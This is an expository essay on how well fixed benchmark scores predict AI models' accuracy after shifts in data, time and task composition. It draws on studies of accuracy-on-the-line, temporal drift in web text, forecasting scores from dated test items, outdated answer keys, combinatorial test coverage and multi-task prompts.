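A different pattern in scores has held in a test on later models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied thousands of open-weight models on six benchmarks. They estimated the score on each benchmark that 98% of models should not exceed for a given amount of pretraining computation. They fitted these limits to models from one period and checked them on models from the next, usually three months later.

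On four benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR), the share of newer models within the old limit differed from the intended 98% by no more than two percentage points. This standard is fairly loose, since it allows up to 4% of newer models to exceed a limit that only 2% were meant to exceed. Newer models exceeded the limit more often on difficult mathematics problems and, to a lesser extent, on instruction following. In a further check on 2,400 models from April 2024 to March 2026, most of the exceptions were again in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable mathematics score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data.

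The study used the same benchmark questions in every period. It therefore shows that compute predicted the best scores of later models on four unchanged tests, but not whether those models would rank in the same order on new requests.

### Changes that break the line

Miller and colleagues also looked for failures and found a serious one in medical images. They trained models to detect tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals, then tested them on samples from a new hospital that stained and photographed its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one, so the original score gave almost no help in choosing between them.

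When Miller and colleagues added noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, a line fitted to the models' accuracies on the original and noisy images had an R² of only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the images. This agrees with their theory, in which a line appears if the change scales all the variation in the data by the same factor. On photographs from wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line and models trained from scratch followed another, so an evaluator who compares two models from different lines may rank them in the wrong order.

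Models that do better on the original distribution can even do worse on a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports this reversal in models trained on digits whose colour gave a clue to the answer, then tested on digits where the clue was weaker. It occurred when many of the training labels were wrong, but when few were wrong, models that did better on the old distribution also did better on the new one. The same reversal occurred with satellite images, but not if training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a milder problem with misleading clues of this kind. When models' accuracy on the new distribution is plotted against their accuracy on the old one, the points follow a curve even after the probit transform.

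An evaluator can check for such trouble without knowing the correct answers. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares how often pairs of models agree with each other on the old data and how often they agree on the new data. Where the models' accuracies on the two datasets lay close to a line, their agreement rates did too, with almost the same slope and intercept. On the hospital and wildlife images, neither accuracy nor agreement lay close to a line. The check suits tasks with a fixed list of labels, because it is easy to count how often two models choose the same label.

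### From ImageNet to practical image tasks

A reliable ranking on one task may not carry over to another with different classes. For *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt took 19 models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% and trained each further on six practical tasks, including identifying animals in photographs, diagnosing cassava leaf disease and grading diabetic eye disease.

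Across all 19 models, higher ImageNet accuracy generally went with better results on the six tasks. Among models with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the connection was weak, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.44. In that group, ten more points on ImageNet went with a gain of half a point or less on four of the tasks, about one point on the animal photographs, and three points on the microscope images of proteins.

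Higher scores were still possible on the eye disease task. Fang and colleagues improved the older models with more data, larger images and more varied training. ResNet-50 then scored 0.896 on a measure of agreement with clinicians, while ResNet-152, the better model on ImageNet, scored 0.890. The winning entry in a public competition on the same task had scored 0.936.

Earlier research had found consistent gains on twelve other datasets, all drawn from the web like ImageNet. Fang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on other web images better than on images from clinics, microscopes or satellites. A ranking is safer to rely on when new requests come from a source similar to the old ones.

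### Hate speech from 2017 to 2022

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) reported that static rankings fail when language changes. In two experiments, the researchers asked 20 models, including GPT-4o and commercial moderation tools, to classify text as toxic or respectful.

The first experiment used Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and measured the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful posts in each year. For hateful posts, F1 combines the share of a model's hateful labels that are correct with the share of hateful posts that it finds. The second experiment used 341 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one of which had a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", in place of an ordinary word. Six of the 20 models labeled the two sentences differently in more than 10% of pairs.

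Di Bonaventura and colleagues then compared the models' rankings with those on four static benchmarks. The table shows their rank correlations beside those calculated from the paper's F1 scores.

| Static benchmark | First experiment, reported | First experiment, from F1 scores | Second experiment, reported | Second experiment, from F1 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | +0.70 | −0.07 | +0.66 |
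| Dynabench | −0.15 | +0.70 | −0.31 | +0.65 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.19 | +0.68 |
| Implicit Hate | −0.28 | +0.66 | +0.19 | +0.57 |

All the reported correlations with the first experiment are negative, but every 90% confidence interval includes zero, so even if the correlations were correct, they would not show that the rankings reverse. They also do not match the published scores. For HateCheck and the first experiment, the squared differences between the models' ranks add up to 396, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 396) / (20 × 399), or 0.70. The models' order on posts from 2017 also predicts their order on posts from 2022, with a correlation of 0.89. The scores therefore support the view that the paper argues against.

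The support for this view is only moderate. Several of the weakest models labeled almost everything non-hateful, so any reasonable test would rank them near the bottom. The static benchmarks were a poor guide to which models did best in the first experiment. The last of four RoBERTa models trained on successive rounds of Dynabench data came first on HateCheck and Implicit Hate but ninth in that experiment. GPT-4o came first in the experiment but fifth on HateCheck and eleventh on Implicit Hate.

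Most models' F1 scores for hateful posts also fell over time. GPT-4o's dropped from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Di Bonaventura and colleagues attribute the decline to changing language, but a change in the mix of posts could explain much of it. One small model never correctly identified a hateful post. If it called every post non-hateful, its scores imply that hateful posts fell from about 50% of the sample to 29%. A classifier that always caught 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 30% of the others would then see its F1 fall from 0.76 to 0.63, even if the language had stayed the same. An evaluator could correct for this kind of change, called label shift, by reweighting.

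### Close competitors

Recent comparisons of language models also show that the overall order is stable but the order of models with close scores is not. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models using only the questions that did not unusually favour one family of models. On five benchmarks, the new and old rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.900 to 0.948, which means that about 3–5% of pairs changed places, leaving ties aside. Zheng and Yang advise against trusting a lead of less than one point without evidence that it holds for a different selection of questions.

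*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares 13 models and reports that rankings were least stable for those in the middle. One finance model's position varied across nine places. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that changing how questions were sampled moved a model's accuracy by an average of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean, and could change which model an evaluator selects.

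Larger changes of task can reorder even systems whose scores were not close. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared models from 2022 to 2024 and found that they typically moved six or seven places in the rankings between tests of common sense and the practical tasks those tests should help predict. Other researchers have found that some language models swapped places when tested on material from later dates.

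### Choosing a system and meeting a threshold

Suppose a developer has two systems that score 92% and 90% on a fixed test suite, and will release a system only if it is right at least 85% of the time. After users' requests change, both scores drop by 12 points, to 80% and 78%. The developer chose the better system, but its error rate has risen from 8% to 20%, and it no longer meets the 85% safety threshold. The ranking doesn't show this because the order hasn't changed.

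Fixed tests are a reasonable basis for choosing between systems that differ by several points, if the new requests are harder for all of them in much the same way, but a poor one for choosing between near-equals or systems with different strengths. A ranking alone cannot show whether a system still meets a threshold. To estimate accuracy on the new requests, the developer also needs the slope and intercept of the line relating it to accuracy on the fixed test. The developer can estimate these by grading several systems on a sample of the new requests. Where the answers are fixed labels, the rate at which the systems agree may be enough without grading.

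## The view that scores expire and must be forecast

A developer can measure a system's current accuracy by grading a sample of today's requests, but has to predict next year's accuracy from older results. Thomas and colleagues argue that evaluators should keep the date of every test item, compute a separate score for each month or year, and forecast the next score from that series. A single score pooled over many years includes results that no longer apply.

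### Earlier work on temporal generalization

Researchers first studied this problem by training models on old text and testing them on newer text. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained two language models on equal amounts of text and tested both on articles from 2018 and 2019. One model's training text ended in September 2017, while the other's included articles from 2018 and 2019, but not the test articles. They compared the models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing evenly among 20 words each time.

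The outdated model's perplexity was 6% higher on one news collection, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection. The gap was wider for test articles written longer after the training period. An outdated model with 60% more parameters predicted text better overall, but the disadvantage of being outdated grew just as fast, and by late 2019 the smaller, up-to-date model predicted text better.

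Accuracy fell much more on some tasks than on others. When Lazaridou and colleagues asked models to name from memory the holders of various government posts in 2019, accuracy dropped substantially as the training cutoff moved further into the past. But when they gave models news articles from 2009 and asked questions about them, a model trained on text up to 2008 scored exactly the same as one trained on text up to 2009. A system that looks up current documents may therefore age more slowly than one that answers from memory.

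In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) assembled six prediction tasks with time-stamped data, trained models on the earlier years and tested them on the later ones. Models trained with standard methods were less accurate on the later years than on held-out data from the training years, by 4 points for land use in satellite images and by 18 points for gender in school yearbook photographs.

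These losses show how large the effect can be, but not how common it is, because Yao and colleagues chose datasets in which performance dropped substantially and gradually. They left out a rainfall dataset because models did about as well without training data from the later months (46.1%) as with it (47.6%), and a dataset on how drugs bind to proteins because performance on it dropped suddenly in 2017.

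### Drift in web text since 2013

Thomas and colleagues began by studying three large collections of training text for language models (FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC). The makers of these collections had filtered Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, in different ways.

From 2013 on, documents in all three collections became longer and easier to compress. Their mix of topics and parts of speech moved further from the 2013 mix almost every year. To compare meaning, the researchers used embedding models, which turn each document into a list of numbers so that similar documents lie close together. Within a single collection, the average position moved about as far over the years as DCLM and Nemotron were from each other in 2013.

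Part of this drift comes from the way Common Crawl gathers pages. The sharpest yearly changes were in 2017, when the number of distinct websites doubled in FineWeb and tripled in the other two collections. Common Crawl's *January 2017 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2017) announced that it had added all accessible pages within two links of the million most popular domains. Nagel (2023), in *Data Collection and Use Cases for NLP*, explains that from 2013 to 2016 Common Crawl relied mainly on addresses donated by the search engine blekko, and from 2017 it selected pages by how central their sites were in the web's network of links. A comparison of 2014 with 2019 therefore measures changes in how pages were collected as well as in what people wrote.

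The change in collection cannot explain all of the drift, which occurred both before and after 2017. AI-generated text may have accelerated the drift recently. In the two collections that extend past 2022, the share of text that an automatic detector estimated to be AI-generated was flat until ChatGPT was released and then rose sharply.

### One model for each year

To find out whether this drift affects models, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of each collection, using about 8.2 billion tokens every time. They measured loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Write L(s, t) for the loss on text from year t of the model trained on text from year s. The excess loss is

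ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

The subtraction is needed because some years' text is harder for every model to predict. In an invented example, the 2015 model has a loss of 3.10 on 2020 text, and the 2020 model has a loss of 3.00. On 2015 text, the 2020 model has a loss of 3.25, and the 2015 model has a loss of 3.20. The 2020 model copes better with the other year's text because its excess loss is smaller (0.05 against 0.10), even though its raw loss is higher (3.25 against 3.10).

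In all three collections, excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between the training year and the test year. It was also larger when a model trained on an earlier year predicted a later one than in the reverse case.

Thomas and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to time running in only one direction. Text from 2020 still discusses the events of 2015 and uses that year's vocabulary, but text from 2015 can't contain names that became known in 2020. In the larger news collection that Lazaridou and colleagues studied, about 27% of the distinct words in each test month had never occurred in the training text. The wider crawl from 2017 may also contribute, since a model trained on many kinds of websites is better prepared for a narrower set than a model trained on the narrower set is for the wider one. Whatever the cause, developers always face the harder direction, because they train and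 test models on existing text and then deploy them on text written later.

### Prediction error and evaluation age

In the main experiment, Thomas and colleagues measured test scores on 12 datasets of dated items, which together span 1999 to 2025. The tasks include classifying patents, matching legal citations to cases, rating the severity of software vulnerabilities and answering questions about the news. They tested 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Six of these are Qwen3 models that can also reason step by step before answering, and the researchers counted the reasoning versions separately, for a total of 19.

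Each model stays the same, and only the date of the test items varies. A model that classifies patents granted from 2006 to 2024 gets 19 yearly scores. To predict its score for 2015, the researchers used only its scores for earlier years.

They first predicted each year's score from a single earlier year, to isolate the effect of evaluation age. For example, a score on items from 2012 has an evaluation age of three years when used to predict 2015. Errors grew with each added year of age from one to eight. In the monthly data, they grew steadily from one month to 48. The largest errors grew most, with the 90th-percentile error rising by about 2.5 points over the 48 months.

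Scores became outdated much faster on LiveCodeBench, a collection of date-stamped programming problems. With related models grouped into families, the mean error rose from 8.2 points for month-old scores to 18.7 points for year-old ones.

A score can become outdated because the system does better on newer items. Thomas and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Both improved over time on StreamingQA, a set of questions about news from 2007 to 2020. Both declined on SCIDOCA, where the task is to identify which paper belongs at each missing citation in a scientific paragraph. On both datasets, older scores were worse predictors.

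The two trends may have different causes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that models know more about times near the end of their training data, which could explain the improvement on news questions. In SCIDOCA, the model chooses from all the papers the source paper cites, so the task gets harder if reference lists get longer.

### Four ways to predict the next score

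The historical mean is the average of all earlier scores. Thomas and colleagues use it to represent the usual practice of pooling test items regardless of date. The opposite approach, which forecasters call persistence, is to use only the latest score. Simple exponential smoothing lies between the two. It keeps a running estimate and moves it part of the way toward each new score:

new estimate = α × new score + (1 − α) × old estimate.

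Suppose a system scores 80%, 76%, 74%, 72% and 70% on test items from five successive years. The table shows each method's forecast for the sixth year, with α set to 0.5. It also shows each forecast's error, in points, if the score continues to fall, to 68%, and if it recovers to 75%.

| Predictor | Calculation | Forecast | Error at 68% | Error at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | (80 + 76 + 74 + 72 + 70) / 5 | 74.4% | 6.4 | 0.6 |
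| Latest score | 70 | 70% | 2 | 5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 80 → 78 → 76 → 74 → 72 | 72% | 4 | 3 |

The latest score is the best forecast if the decline is real, and the historical mean is the best if the low scores were a temporary dip. Smoothing is never the best of the three here, but it avoids the largest errors. With α at 0.5, the latest score has half the weight in the final estimate and the score before it has a quarter.

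Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, analyse this trade-off mathematically. Suppose that an evaluator averages the k most recent results, and that the true accuracy changes by at most Δ from one result to the next. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the error of the average is at most

(k − 1)Δ + 1/√k.

Including older results increases the first term because they describe a different situation, and reduces the second because a larger sample is less noisy. The best k is proportional to Δ^(−2/3), so if accuracy drifts eight times as fast, the evaluator should average only a quarter as many results. Evaluators rarely know Δ, so Han and colleagues give a method for choosing the window from the data. The method estimates current accuracy and does not extrapolate.

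Chronos-2, a more elaborate forecaster from Amazon, is a neural network with 120 million parameters, pretrained on real and artificial time series from many fields (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026, *Chronos-2*). It can forecast a series from its past values without first being trained on that series. It returns quantiles as well as a single number. If the 10% quantile is 83%, for instance, the forecast gives a one-in-ten chance of a score below 83%. A developer with a minimum standard needs this more than a central estimate.

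### How much forecasting reduced the error

Thomas and colleagues compared the methods wherever a model had at least five years or 12 months of earlier results. The table gives the mean error in points.

| Predictor | 12 datasets, yearly | 12 datasets, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
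| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

Using only the latest score reduced the error by about a third on the yearly data, a fifth on the monthly data and 45.1% on LiveCodeBench. The method requires dated test items but no software.

The reductions are smaller in absolute terms on the 12 datasets, at 1.1 points for yearly data and 0.4 for monthly data. Reductions of this size could matter to a developer whose system is close to a threshold, but few others would notice them. On LiveCodeBench the reduction is seven points, but even the best forecast is off by 8.5 points on average, so a developer who needs 85% accuracy could not rely on a forecast of 90%.

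The best forecasting method depends on the data, roughly as the analysis by Han and colleagues suggests. Monthly scores on the 12 datasets change little from one month to the next, so smoothing, which averages out noise, beats using the latest score. Over a full year the scores drift further, and the latest score does slightly better than smoothing. Extending a straight line is risky on yearly data, where it did worse than repeating the last score. The share of directive Claude conversations in 2025 shows the same risk, since its rise reversed within months.

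The historical mean is also fairly easy to beat. It gives a result from ten years ago as much weight as last year's, which resembles a benchmark built up over decades. Many benchmarks instead have questions from a single short period, so the experiment with single earlier years describes their scores better.

### Using forecasts to choose a model

Thomas and colleagues found cases in which the ranking of models changed over time, which weakens the defence that fixed tests still rank models correctly even when accuracies change. In sorting papers by subject from their titles, Llama-3.1-70B should have been the best model in all 11 years they tried to predict, judging by the historical mean, but Qwen3-32B with step-by-step reasoning was best in 10 of them. Qwen had overtaken Llama on newer papers, but the average still consisted mostly of results from before the change.

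This was the worst failure in the study. To measure how often forecasts lead to a poor choice in general, the researchers took every shortlist of a given size from the 19 models and chose the model with the highest forecast from each. They counted a choice as poor if the chosen model scored more than two points below the best model on the shortlist. On yearly data, methods that accounted for dates roughly halved the rate of poor choices compared with the historical mean.

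The monthly results are less favourable to the simplest method. The latest score was better than the historical mean for predicting accuracy but worse for choosing a model. Chronos-2 was better for both tasks.

Thomas and colleagues explain this by dividing each forecast's error into the average error across all models for that dataset and month, and the remainder for the individual model. Suppose two models are forecast to score 82% and 80% but actually score 77% and 76%. The errors are 5 and 4 points, so the average error is 4.5 points. This shared error can come from an unusually hard month, and it makes both forecasts wrong without affecting which model ranks first.

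Removing the shared part shrank the latest score's monthly advantage over the historical mean from 19.8% to 3.3%, so most of that advantage had come from tracking how hard the test items were for every model. Chronos-2 kept more of its advantage, which shrank from 38.2% to 23.3%. On yearly data, the latest score's advantage shrank from 35.1% to 25.5%, which fits with its success in choosing models there.

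The large shared component gives some support to the view that rankings are more stable than accuracies. It also means a developer needs to decide what a forecast is for before choosing a method. The latest monthly score is a reasonable guide to a system's accuracy next month, but a longer or smoothed record is safer for choosing between two systems.

The effect of evaluation age also varies by field. In another experiment, Thomas and colleagues trained some models on all web text up to a given year and others on only the last five years of it. In 97% of cases, the most recent yearly test identified the version that would do better the following year. With tests five years old, the success rate fell to 51% on general web text, about chance, but hardly changed on biomedical and arXiv papers. Evaluators in a slow-moving field may therefore be able to use old tests to choose models, even if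 tests of that age would be useless elsewhere.

### Dated documents and user requests

The 12 datasets consist of patents, court cases, scientific papers and similar documents, and none is a record of what people asked a deployed system. Most items carry the date of the underlying document, and for several datasets the researchers drew the same number of items from every year. The scores therefore measure how accuracy changes within one task, but not what happens when the mix of tasks shifts, as it did on Copilot.

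A developer could allow for both kinds of change by forecasting accuracy for each type of request and weighting each forecast by that type's expected share of requests. Like any reweighting, this fails for new combinations of tasks, because they have no earlier scores.

The study also tested its forecasts in hindsight. Four of the datasets end by 2022, before any of the 19 models was released, so a model may have been trained on text about the period being forecast. That cannot happen with real future requests. Thomas and colleagues could check for this problem on LiveCodeBench. When they forecast scores only for months after each model's training data ended, using the latest score still reduced the error by 49.4%. When they also based the forecasts only on scores from those months, the reduction was 39.0%. The latest score's advantage on LiveCodeBench therefore does not depend on old problems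 that the models might have seen, but nobody has shown the same for all 12 datasets.

Real services also change because companies update their models after release. The 19 models in the study stayed fixed, but *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) found that the three best commercial models often swapped places from one day to the next in August 2026.

### Changes in sources and labels

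A trend in scores can come from how people made the test. One of the 12 datasets asks models to assign subject headings to biomedical papers from 2010 to 2025. The National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE 2022 Initiative* (2021) announced a move to automated assignment of these headings. According to *A scoping review of automated indexing in Medline* (2025), the switch had a profound effect on the headings' precision, accuracy and completeness. If a model's score changes after 2022, the cause may be a change in the papers or in the answer key.

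Dates can also be misleading. The arXiv dataset dates each paper by its last update, so a paper written in 2009 and revised in 2015 counts as a 2015 paper.

Whether scores show a trend over time can depend on the form of the questions. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that models did worse on fill-in-the-blank questions from papers published after the models' training data ended. The decline disappeared when a language model turned the same papers into multi-step problems. A forecast based on one kind of question may therefore be wrong for the other.

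Answer keys can also go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, took the questions with time-dependent answers from five popular benchmarks and searched the web for current answers in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the benchmarks' answers no longer matched. On 17–24% of these questions, depending on the benchmark, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong under the old key.

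The 64% figure is probably too high. It comes from BoolQ, whose questions have yes-or-no answers, so even random answers would disagree with the key only about half the time. In a manual check, the automatic search was right in about 90% of cases, so some of the apparent changes are search errors. Still, an outdated key can lower a system's score while its real accuracy stays the same. A forecaster could predict that drop perfectly and still mislead the developer about the system's accuracy, so the evaluator has to correct the key before forecasting anything.

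### Sudden breaks

Forecasts extend patterns in past scores, so they can't predict an event that those scores show no sign of. The sudden drop in the drug-binding data that Yao and colleagues excluded is one example. Another is the sudden change in requests to xAI's models in November 2025.

Suppose the system in the invented series scores 50% in the sixth year because a new group of users has arrived. All three methods forecast a score at least 20 points too high. If the score then stays at 50%, their forecasts adjust at very different speeds. For the seventh year, the latest score gives a forecast of 50%, smoothing gives 61% and the historical mean gives 70.3%.

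Han and colleagues consider the same situation and show that, after a break, the evaluator should use only the results collected since the break. Their method can find the break automatically, but it needs enough new results to distinguish a real break from chance. A developer who tests once a year might rely on the old forecast for most of a year before learning of the change. With monthly tests, the delay could be a few weeks. If the developer causes the break, for example by launching a product for a new group of customers, a trial with some of those customers can provide the new results before the launch.

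## The view that skills tested separately do not predict skills combined

When a request combines familiar features in a new way, there are no earlier results to forecast from or reweight, so an evaluator has to infer the system's accuracy from tests of the separate parts. Some researchers argue that this inference is unreliable because a model can succeed at every part and still fail at the whole. They note that a suite can contain only a few of the possible combinations, and in their experiments models did worse on combined tasks than on the same tasks alone.

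### How many combinations a suite can cover

Suppose requests differ in ten features, such as language, length and subject, and each feature has four possible values. The features can combine in 4^10, or 1,048,576, ways. A suite of 1,000 items covers less than 0.1% of these combinations.

Covering every pair of values takes far fewer items. Ten features form 45 pairs, and each pair of features has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 720 pairs of values. One item contains 45 of these (for example, a long legal question in French contains "French and long", "French and legal" and "long and legal"), so a test suite needs at least 720/45 = 16 items. The table gives the same calculation for larger groups.

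| Features considered together | Combinations of values | Combinations in one item | Lower bound on items needed | Average appearances in 1,000 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 45 | 16 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 120 | 64 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 210 | 256 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 0.001 |

A suite may need more items than the lower bound. Sixteen items could cover all 720 pairs only if no pair appeared twice, which is impossible with ten features. Each value would have to appear in exactly four items, so each item would share its value of a given feature with three others. Over ten features, that makes 30 matches with only 15 other items, so at least one of those items must match it on two or more features and repeat a pair.

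A covering array is a table of tests in which every combination of t values appears at least once. NIST notes that the smallest size of a covering array is generally unknown. For four features with two values each, eight tests can cover every combination of three values, compared with 16 tests for every combination of all four.

A suite that covers only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations still gives a good estimate of a system's accuracy if its items are a random sample of the requests the system will receive. Coverage matters when the items come from another source, as they do in most suites, or when the evaluator wants to know whether a particular combination causes problems.

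### Combinatorial testing at NIST

Software engineers have used covering arrays for decades. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes studies from 1999 to 2004 that counted how many input conditions had to hold at once to trigger a software failure. Most failures needed one or two conditions, and progressively fewer needed three or more. For example, a program might fail only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2, so testing each condition alone would miss the fault. NIST (2016) reported that nobody had found a failure involving more than six conditions. If that holds for a given program, a covering array that tests every six-way combination of input values is nearly as good as testing every possible input.

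*Assured Autonomy*, a presentation by NIST researcher Kuhn, gives similar examples from automated driving. In one, a camera failed to recognize a white truck against a bright sky, a failure that required both conditions. In another, sensors missed street signs and pedestrians because of the combination of rain, the angle of the car and the direction of the sun.

Kuhn also shows how to measure the coverage of a test suite not designed as a covering array. In one example, four tests of four two-valued features contain 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%, although they contain only a quarter of the 16 complete combinations. The evaluator can then add tests for the five missing pairs.

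In machine learning, the same method can compare two datasets. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a measure of the combinations that a model meets in testing or operation but never met in training. If T is the set of combinations in the new data and S is the set in the training data, the measure is

|T \ S| / |T|,

the share of the combinations in T that are absent from S. It is 0 if the training data contain all of them and 1 if they contain none. Unlike the compound divergence of Keysers and colleagues, it ignores how often each combination occurs.

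Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, applied this idea to models that move from one dataset to another. Kuhn describes one case, a program that looks for airplanes in satellite images. A model trained on 21,151 images from Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, but a model trained on 10,849 northern images did not do worse on the southern ones. The researchers described each image by 12 features, each divided into three ranges. They found that 12% of the pairs of values in the northern images were missing from the southern set, while only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern set. The drop in performance is consistent with the missing pairs but not with the number of images, since the model trained on more images was the one that did worse in the new region. This is a single comparison,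 though, and the explanation came after the result.

In *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning*, Badorf, Durso and colleagues (2026) used the frequencies of combinations to decide which features a model could drop. Their results were comparable to those of principal component analysis.

These methods need a list of features and values. A program with 12 numerical inputs already supplies one, but there is no agreed list for written requests. A suite that covers every pair on one list may still omit a feature that matters.

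### Covering a pair and measuring accuracy on it

A conventional program that fails on a certain pair of conditions usually fails every time, so one test of the pair finds the fault. A language model may get four out of five requests that combine the two conditions right. A single test then has an 80% chance of missing the fault, and an evaluator needs 14 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

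Estimating the accuracy takes more test items. In a random suite of 1,000 items, each pair from the example above appears about 62 times. If the system gets 90% of them right, the 95% confidence interval is about eight points either way. A triple appears only about 16 times, so at the same accuracy the interval is about 15 points either way. An evaluator searching for the worst pair should also retest the lowest-scoring ones on new items, because even if the true accuracy were 90% on every pair, a handful of the 720 would score below 80% by chance.

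How often a combination appears also matters in training. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a model learns from repeated examples, so a combination that appears only once in the training data may not influence it. In their pilot study of several older machine-learning methods, uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding data did not always remove the effect.

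### Skill-Mix

Skill-Mix, a test from 2023, generates new combinations of skills instead of storing a fixed list. It randomly picks a topic and k skills, such as using a metaphor, and asks the model to write a short text on that topic that shows all k skills. A list of 100 skills contains 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five, so most sets of five are unlikely to have appeared with the same topic in the training data. Raising k makes the test harder.

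The random draw also solves part of the coverage problem, since a few hundred texts are enough to estimate average performance over millions of possible sets of skills. But this average weights every set equally, even though users often request a few sets and never request most of the others. The test also depends on a grader, usually another language model, that can identify several skills in one short text.

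### Accumulated error

If a model gets each step of a five-step task right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all five right about 77% of the time (0.95^5). Having five chances to make a mistake is enough to explain the drop from 95% to 77%, without any failure to combine skills. Only a result below 77% needs another explanation.

For steps with accuracies p₁ to pₙ, this independence baseline is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. It can be wrong because errors often occur together. With two steps at 80% each, the baseline is 64%. The model gets both steps right on 80% of problems if its errors on the two steps always fall on the same problems, and on 60% if they never do.

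*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits the questions in Bamboogle, a benchmark that chains two facts, into their separate steps. A question of this kind would be "What is the capital of Africa's second-largest country?" On average, 16 models scored 69% on each step. Multiplying each model's two scores gives an average estimate of 48% for getting both steps right, but the models actually did so on 53% of the questions. An evaluator who has the individual results should therefore count the questions with both steps right rather than multiply averages.

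The compositionality gap is the share of cases in which a model solves every part alone but fails the task that combines them. Alazraki and colleagues use the term for the share of problems on which the model solves both parts, minus its accuracy on the combined problems. This difference is usually smaller than the first measure, because models sometimes solve a combined problem even when they fail one of its parts alone.

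### Ten solved tasks in one prompt

Researchers can also leave the tasks unchanged and put several in the same prompt. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, did this with seven open-weight models on eight datasets, and with Claude Opus 5 on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. For each model, they kept only the tasks it had solved alone in all three attempts. They then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these tasks into one prompt and asked for the answers in order. They call the number of tasks in a prompt the composition size, k.

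Li and colleagues graded each answer separately, so one wrong answer did not make the others wrong. Accuracy on the combined tasks should therefore be compared with accuracy on the same tasks given alone, not with a product of accuracies. They measured accuracy on the tasks alone in new attempts, which matters because the tasks were selected partly by luck. A task that a model solves 80% of the time has a 51% chance of being solved in all three selection attempts.

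With ten tasks in a prompt, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, and all seven open-weight models also lost accuracy. Suppose a user needs all ten answers to be right, and putting the tasks in one prompt lowers accuracy per task from 98% to 91%. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right falls from 82% to 39%. Accumulated error alone would lower it to 82%, and the further drop to 39% comes from combining the tasks.

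### Less thinking for each task

Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the amount of reasoning that a model does for each task. Write T(k) for the number of tokens a model spends thinking about a task when the prompt contains k tasks. The researchers found that

T(k) / T(1) ≈ k^m,

with a median m of −0.54 across the open-weight models and datasets.

| Tasks in the prompt | Thinking per task, compared with the task alone | Total thinking, compared with one task |
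|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 3 | 55% | 1.7 times |
| 6 | 38% | 2.3 times |
| 10 | 29% | 2.9 times |
| 20 | 20% | 4.0 times |

Reasoning shrank by about the same share on long and short tasks, but this reduced accuracy more on the long ones. Suppose a model working on one task at a time spends 1,000 tokens on a task that needs 200, and 8,000 on a task that needs 6,000. In a prompt with ten tasks, it spends about 290 tokens on the first, which is still enough, and about 2,300 on the second, which is too few. In most of the experiments, accuracy did fall most on the tasks with the longest reasoning.

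To test this explanation, the researchers gave models one task at a time but cut off their reasoning at about the length they had used in a combined prompt. Accuracy fell in the same pattern, and by more than with combined prompts. Shorter reasoning is therefore enough to lower accuracy, although a sudden cut is harsher than reasoning that a model keeps short on its own. Most responses used less than a quarter of the space available, so the length of the prompts was not the problem.

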